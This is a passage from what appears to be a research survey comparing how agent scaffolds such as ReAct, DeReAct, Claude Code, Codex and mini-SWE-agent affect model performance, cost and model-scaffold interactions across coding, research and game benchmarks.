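In 2025, Cemri and colleagues used records of multi-agent runs to classify the ways they fail. Later papers citing this work single out poor communication, stopping before the task is complete and inadequate checking of the result. An estimate based only on how often each agent gets its own step right does not account for these failures.

Adding a checking agent doesn't necessarily solve the last problem. In MAS-Zero, one of the automatic frameworks that Jwalapuram and colleagues tested, a verifier chooses among answers from several workflows. With GPT-4o, it picked the first answer listed over 45% of the time. Answers from the later rounds made up less than 15% of its choices, although running those rounds still added to the cost.

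Checks by ordinary software can be more dependable. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, split the writing of formal system designs among agents that generate, check and repair them, with software checks before each design moves on. Across three models, this reliably produced more designs with valid syntax than a single agent did. Whether the designs were also more accurate depended on the model. A syntax checker can't detect that a valid design describes the wrong system.

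### Splitting the control loop of one agent

In ReAct, the same model proposes an action, decides that it may go ahead and declares the task complete. *DeReAct* (October 2026) divides these decisions among three modules, each a separately prompted model:

- The Brain proposes the next command.
- The Critic blocks commands that break a rule or a requirement of the task. It doesn't judge the strategy.
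- The Context Manager rewrites a short summary after each command, using only facts supported by what the environment returned. It accepts a final answer only if the summary contains enough evidence that the task is complete.

The summary omits the Brain's unverified reasoning, which prevents an early guess from later being treated as fact. The Brain still receives part of the raw history, because a summary can leave out details the Brain needs.

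The researchers tested the system on GAIA, a set of questions that require research with tools, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The table shows DeReAct's average success rate on a single attempt and the change from ReAct in percentage points.

| Brain | GAIA | Change | SWE-bench Verified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 41.4% | +6.5 | 44.0% | +7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.5% | +4.2 | 54.1% | +5.2 |
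| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.6% | +1.0 | 65.6% | −0.3 |

The gains shrank as the Brain got stronger. Sonnet's gain on GAIA and both of Opus's changes could be due to chance. The comparison matches the number of attempts but not tokens, so it doesn't show whether DeReAct would beat several ReAct runs that used the same total number of tokens.

The two added modules helped on different tasks. With Qwen on SWE-bench, adding only the Critic raised the score by 6.6 points, while adding only the Context Manager lowered it by 3.5. The Context Manager did this despite rejecting 93% of the proposed final answers, so a high rejection rate does not show that a check is useful. On GAIA, the Context Manager alone added 4.9 points and the Critic alone added 0.7.

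A weak checker can also lower a strong model's score. On GAIA, with Opus as the Brain, the system scored 5.0 points below ReAct when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the Context Manager, and 1.0 point above ReAct when Opus was also the Context Manager.

Success rates may understate how much the Context Manager helps, because ReAct sometimes reached the right answer by guessing. Among the GAIA tasks that DeReAct failed with Opus after the Context Manager rejected an answer, ReAct solved 15.6%, but only a fifth of those solutions rested on evidence it had found. A user who needs to rely on an answer may prefer a system that keeps looking for evidence, even if its benchmark score is no higher.

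## Testing whether a scaffold still helps a stronger model

DeReAct beat ReAct on software bugs by seven points with Qwen3-Coder-480B as its main model, but the two tied with Claude Opus 4.5. Perhaps stronger models need less help. Controlled experiments from 2026 have produced conflicting results on this, partly because a scaffold does two jobs. It supplies things that a model can't produce by writing text, such as tools (including an interpreter to run programs), lasting memory and a way to trim a long record. It may also impose reasoning steps, such as checking the result in a separate call or planning first, though a model can learn to plan without being told.

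### Several scaffolds crossed with several models

To find out whether a scaffold's benefit depends on the model, researchers need scores for several models with several scaffolds on the same tasks. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in such scores into parts due to the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them and repeated runs. For a model m with a scaffold h, a simple version is

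Y(m, h) = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + noise

Here μ is the overall average, αₘ is the model's advantage over the average model, and βₕ is the scaffold's average benefit. The interaction γₘₕ is what a particular pairing of model and scaffold adds or loses beyond those three terms. If a planning scaffold raises a weak model from 40% to 55% and a strong one from 75% to 80%, the weak model gains 10 points more than the strong one, and that difference is an interaction. Comparing scaffolds on a single model can't reveal this interaction.

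Random variation between runs can hide a scaffold's effect. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which ten runs of one unchanged agent on the same software tasks differed by up to 6 points, so it compares every change of scaffold with a rerun in which nothing changed. By its calculation, a test with 445 tasks detects a 5-point difference between two scaffolds about 80% of the time. With 45 tasks, researchers would miss even a 13-point difference about half the time. Testing whether a scaffold's effect differs between a weaker and a stronger model is harder, because the standard error is about 1.4 times as large. With 445 tasks, the effects would have to differ by roughly 7 points to be detected equally often.

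### Why a leaderboard can't answer the question

On most public leaderboards, each developer chooses the scaffold and settings for its model. The resulting score combines the model's ability, the scaffold's average benefit and the fit between them. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro when all used the same standard scaffold. On a related benchmark, switching Grok 4 from an open scaffold to its developer's own added 14 to 16 points, so changing scaffolds can easily reorder a ranking of models.

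A scaffold and a model interact when the scaffold helps some models more than others, and a change in ranking doesn't always show this. The same paper reports that adding a search agent raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. It calls this a visible interaction, but such similar gains mean there was almost none. They change the ranking only if some entrants have the search agent and others don't. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports a real interaction, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat a MiniMax model with the Codex scaffold and lost to it with OpenCode. Similarly, *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific tasks with both Claude Code and Codex, and neither scaffold was consistently better.

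### From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs from Python projects, and a fix counts only if the code then passes hidden tests. The table uses results collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent, 23.2% | Agentless, 38.8% | 15.6 |
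| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | mini-SWE-agent, 52.8% | SWE-agent with tools, 63.2% | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | mini-SWE-agent, 64.9% | SWE-agent with tools, 72.4% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | mini-SWE-agent, 67.6% | SWE-agent with tools, 73.2% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent, 76.8% | OpenHands, 77.6% | 0.8 |

Agentless, which produced GPT-4o's best score, has no agent loop. Its control code takes the model through locating the faulty code, writing a repair and validating it, always in that order. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) contrasts this single pass with SWE-agent, which offers the model up to 35 tools and lets it revise its work in response to feedback. AutoCodeRover, in which the scaffold also directs the work, scored 38.4% with GPT-4o, almost the same as Agentless. GPT-4o therefore seems to have lost about 15 points when it had to direct itself. Having the scaffold direct the work no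 longer helped with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 50.8% with Agentless and 53.0% with OpenHands, where the model directs the work.

mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python that give the model a command line and little else. OpenHands adds file editing, web browsing and a Python environment, yet with Opus 4.5 it scored only 0.8 points higher.

Guo and colleagues warn that these results don't come from a controlled experiment, since reasoning settings, retries and model versions differ. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in the small scaffold with extended thinking but 74.4% with medium reasoning, and using the lower score would make the gap 3.2 points. The first and last rows also compare different pairs of scaffolds. The three middle rows are better evidence of narrowing because they all compare the same two scaffolds.

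The survey also includes the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, where strong models' scores vary widely across scaffolds. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 59.4% to 80.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 from 58.0% to 76.4%, and the older GPT-5 from 33.9% to 49.6%. However, the range tends to grow with the number of entries, so a model with many entries can look more sensitive to its scaffold than one with few.

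### Narrowing near the top of a benchmark

A scaffold's gain in success rate can shrink with a stronger model even if the scaffold helps as much as before, because success rates can't exceed 100%. Comparing odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, accounts for this limit. For example, a scaffold that doubles the odds raises a 50% success rate to 67%, a gain of 17 points, but raises a 90% rate to only 95%, a gain of 5 points.

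The ceiling at 100% can't explain all the narrowing in the table. GPT-4o's odds of success were 2.1 times as high with Agentless as with SWE-agent. The same odds ratio would raise a score of 76.8% to 87.4%, a gap of almost 11 points. The odds ratios for the three middle gaps also shrink, from 1.54 to 1.42 to 1.31. But the real ceiling may be lower than 100%, because some tasks can be impossible or wrongly graded.

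Liu and Han's experiment illustrates the ceiling. They ran four models with three scaffolds on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks, although Opus 5.5 completed only 391 of the tasks with all three scaffolds. The table gives first-run scores in percent.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
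| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 |

Qwen3.8-27B's scores differ by 9.2 points and Opus 5.5's by only 2.0. But Qwen's gap is an odds ratio of 1.6, which would add only 2.6 points to a score of 93.1%, so Opus 5.5's small gap is weak evidence that it depends less on its scaffold. DeepSeek's gap grew from 0.2 points to 3.4 when the researchers repeated the runs.

The Qwen gap seems to have come from how OpenCode handles long outputs, not from how it makes a model reason. When a response reached the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue and OpenCode didn't. Thirty-four of OpenCode's runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased successes from 86 to 99 in 146 attempts at the affected tasks, which fits this explanation but isn't statistically significant. A stronger model with equally long responses could have the same problem.

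Liu and Han also tested seven models on the 45 hardest tasks. Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of them with every scaffold. Across models, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning them, while changing the model changed 26%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one large exception. It scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent, the opposite direction from Qwen's difference.

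Scaffolds can differ much more in token use than in accuracy. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found accuracy differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds on the same model, but up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task.

### METR's default scaffolds

In February 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is roughly how long a task can take a human before the agent's success rate falls to half. METR ran Opus 4.5 with a ReAct loop and with Claude Code, and GPT-5 with Codex and with METR's own Triframe. Triframe uses separate model calls to suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them before it carries one out.

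METR estimated the uncertainty by resampling its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget hardly changed its result.

This shows that two elaborate scaffolds added little for two strong models, but not that they had added more for earlier ones. METR had also seen no major improvement from Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, so elaborate scaffolds may never have had an advantage on its tasks. Its preliminary results did suggest that the better scaffold differs between models of similar strength, with Opus 4.5 doing better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

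All four scaffolds let the model act and see results. They differed mainly in their prompts, to-do lists and use of extra agents, so the test is better evidence about imposed steps than about supplied tools. Some of those steps backfired. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realized at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR notes that developers mostly use Claude Code and Codex with a person checking in, which its tests don't allow. It also notes that its versions of both were still rough.

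### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

The strongest challenge to the idea that better models need less scaffolding is *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026). It tested three scaffolds with five models on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. In the second, a planner, an actor and a rater took turns until the rater accepted the answer. The third wrote a plan and then handed it to an executor. Starace had preregistered a prediction that frontier models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

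The table gives accuracy in percent on the harder questions (Level 2). A software fault ended some runs early. The first four columns of numbers exclude those runs, and the last column counts them as wrong.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap | Gap with lost runs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 10 |
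| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7, the most capable Claude model tested, had the largest gap. To test for an interaction, Starace modeled the probability p of a correct answer as

log(p / (1 − p)) = question + level + model + scaffold + (scaffold × model)

Adding the last term improved the fit far more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001), so the scaffolds' effects differed between models. The formula uses the logarithm of the odds, which partly accounts for the ceiling. The prediction that frontier models would be less sensitive failed at Level 2 but held on the easier Level 1 questions when the lost runs were excluded, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

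The size of the Opus gap is uncertain because the fault ended 314 runs, all of them on Claude models with the two structured scaffolds. Leaving these runs out means assuming they would have gone as well as the others. But the fault was linked to runs in which the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the context, so it probably affected long and difficult attempts more often. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

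The gap may also reflect a difference in tools, because the ReAct agent operated a web browser page by page, whereas the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, and the difference between them was 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. Within the Claude family, then, the choice between these two scaffolds mattered less for stronger models. Gemini is an exception, because it did 11 points better with plan-then-execute, a statistically reliable difference.

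Opus's 28-point gain over ReAct could therefore be mostly due to better web tools. At Level 2, the ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 and 6 for the others, which is consistent with the browser taking more steps to find the same information. Running ReAct with the search tool would show whether this is the case.

Starace also left reasoning mode off for every model to control costs, so the planning steps may have replaced thinking that the models would otherwise have done. In Liu and Han's experiment, turning off thinking for a Qwen model lowered mini-SWE-agent's score by 11 points but raised Claude Code's by 2 and OpenCode's by 3. The 11-point drop is only about five tasks, but it suggests that a bare scaffold relies more on the model's own reasoning.

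### Equal scores and different solutions on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce a scientific paper's results using the paper's code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in December 2025, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark developers' own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Claude Code. Among earlier models, Sonnet 4 scored 14 points higher with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5 scored 18 points higher, but Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with CORE-Agent. The developers suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

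Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later corrected the benchmark and retested three models in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. The last column shows results with Claude Code for the Opus models and Codex for GPT-5.4.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

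With Opus 4.5, the gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code had shrunk from 36 points to under 8, or three of the 39 tasks. The two results are compatible because the benchmark had changed. Nadgir and colleagues had fixed errors in 15 tasks, dealt with shortcuts in 20 and added ten new tasks. In the first version, correcting grading mistakes and dropping one impossible task raised Claude Code's score from 78% to 95%. The original post doesn't give a corrected score for CORE-Agent, so we don't know how much of the 36-point gap came from grading mistakes.

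Large gaps remained even with better grading. GPT-5.4 scored 44 points lower with CORE-Agent than with Codex, while Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent, so the scaffold suited one strong model much better than another. Reasoning settings varied between some runs, which makes the smaller differences in the table hard to interpret.

With Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent and OpenCode each solved 32 tasks, including six that the other didn't, so their results differed on 12. This alone doesn't prove that the scaffolds have different strengths, because two independent runs with an 82.1% chance of success on every task would differ on about 11 (2 × 0.821 × 0.179, or 29% of tasks). Real tasks vary in difficulty, so two runs of the same scaffold would probably differ on fewer, but the comparison didn't include a rerun.

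The logs give better evidence. Across the three models, OpenCode's failures were mostly timeouts, missing software and abandoned attempts, while more than half of CORE-Agent's came from calculating or reporting the wrong quantity. Opus 4.5 read answers off a picture of a graph in 62% of CORE-Agent runs and 3% of Claude Code runs. Reading a graph worked well after the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on that code. Runs that repaired the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for runs that rewrote it. CORE-Agent's problem seems to be that it led models to use the less reliable method, rather than that it lacked a tool.

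### A small scaffold effect among scientific agents

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) appears to show that scaffolds hardly matter. The study ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B with two scaffolds in eight scientific domains, for more than 25,000 runs, and estimated how much each factor contributed to predicting success. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

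These shares depend on how different the tested options are. Suppose three models average 30%, 50% and 70%, and one scaffold adds two points to each while another subtracts two. The variance is 267 between models and 4 between scaffolds, so the scaffold's share is 1.5%. If the scaffolds added and subtracted ten points, their share would be 27%. The study's three models differed widely in ability, but its scaffolds, a ReAct loop and a structured tool-calling loop, work in much the same way and used the same standardized tools. The finding is therefore good evidence that choosing between those two loops makes little difference, but weak evidence about scaffolds in general. A small average effect could also hide an interaction, where a scaffold helps one model and hurts another.

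The researchers also tested a much stronger form of help, giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, including its reasoning, tool calls and results. One or two steps were enough to improve performance in some routine workflows, but in tasks such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. On those tasks, a good start apparently couldn't replace the ability to interpret new evidence.

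### A general and a specialized agent on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive visual games whose rules the player has to discover. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) used it to compare a general agent with a specialized one, both on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The general agent received the game's instructions and could organize its own work. The specialized agent's scaffold sorted observations by level and attempt, required a written model of the game and controlled when to restart, but supplied no extra rules or solutions. Scores combine progress through the levels with the number of actions taken, relative to human players.

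| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Specialized agent | Gap | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 53.2 | 25.6 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 71.1 | 20.7 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 92.2 | 21.4 | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 97.9 | 8.3 | 79% |

The gap in points narrows with the strongest configuration, but the specialized scaffold closes a growing share of the distance to a perfect score, from about a third to almost four-fifths. The gap could be smaller because there is less room to improve.

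Since both agents had the same information about the games, the gain came mostly from imposed organization and control. Rodionov also tested one of those controls separately by adding a short script to a variant of the general agent. The script restarted the game after each loss, a step already in the agent's instructions, and closed 34% to 60% of the variant's gap to the specialized agent. Even a strong model may therefore not reliably follow a useful procedure it has been given.

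Extra computation could also explain some of the gain. The specialized agent's token cost was almost seven times the general agent's with GPT-5.5 at high effort and about 1.7 times with GPT-5.6 Sol. Rodionov didn't compare the agents at equal cost.

### Changing one component at a time

Comparing whole scaffolds does not separate the effects of tools, memory, prompts and planning. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) kept one simple agent loop and varied its planning, tools and handling of long contexts. It compared 176 matched settings, using four models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

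Ready-made tools improved results for models that were weak at using a command line. Models that were good at it did well with the command line alone, at much lower cost. A tool can therefore become unnecessary when a model can do the same job another way. In Liu and Han's tests of Claude Opus 5, removing either Claude Code's file-editing tools or its command line changed the number of hard tasks solved by at most one out of 45. They didn't remove both, which would have left the model without an obvious way to edit and test code.

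Memory and context management can matter when the model's context window is too small. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score with a 20,000-token window. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes another ablation, in which an automated system improved a bare command-line scaffold until it reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The gains came from tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools), and changing the system prompt alone didn't produce them.

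Of the components, planning changed most clearly in its effect as models got stronger. In the study of 176 settings, it raised the accuracy of weaker models. For stronger models, it made little difference to accuracy but reduced the cost of a run.
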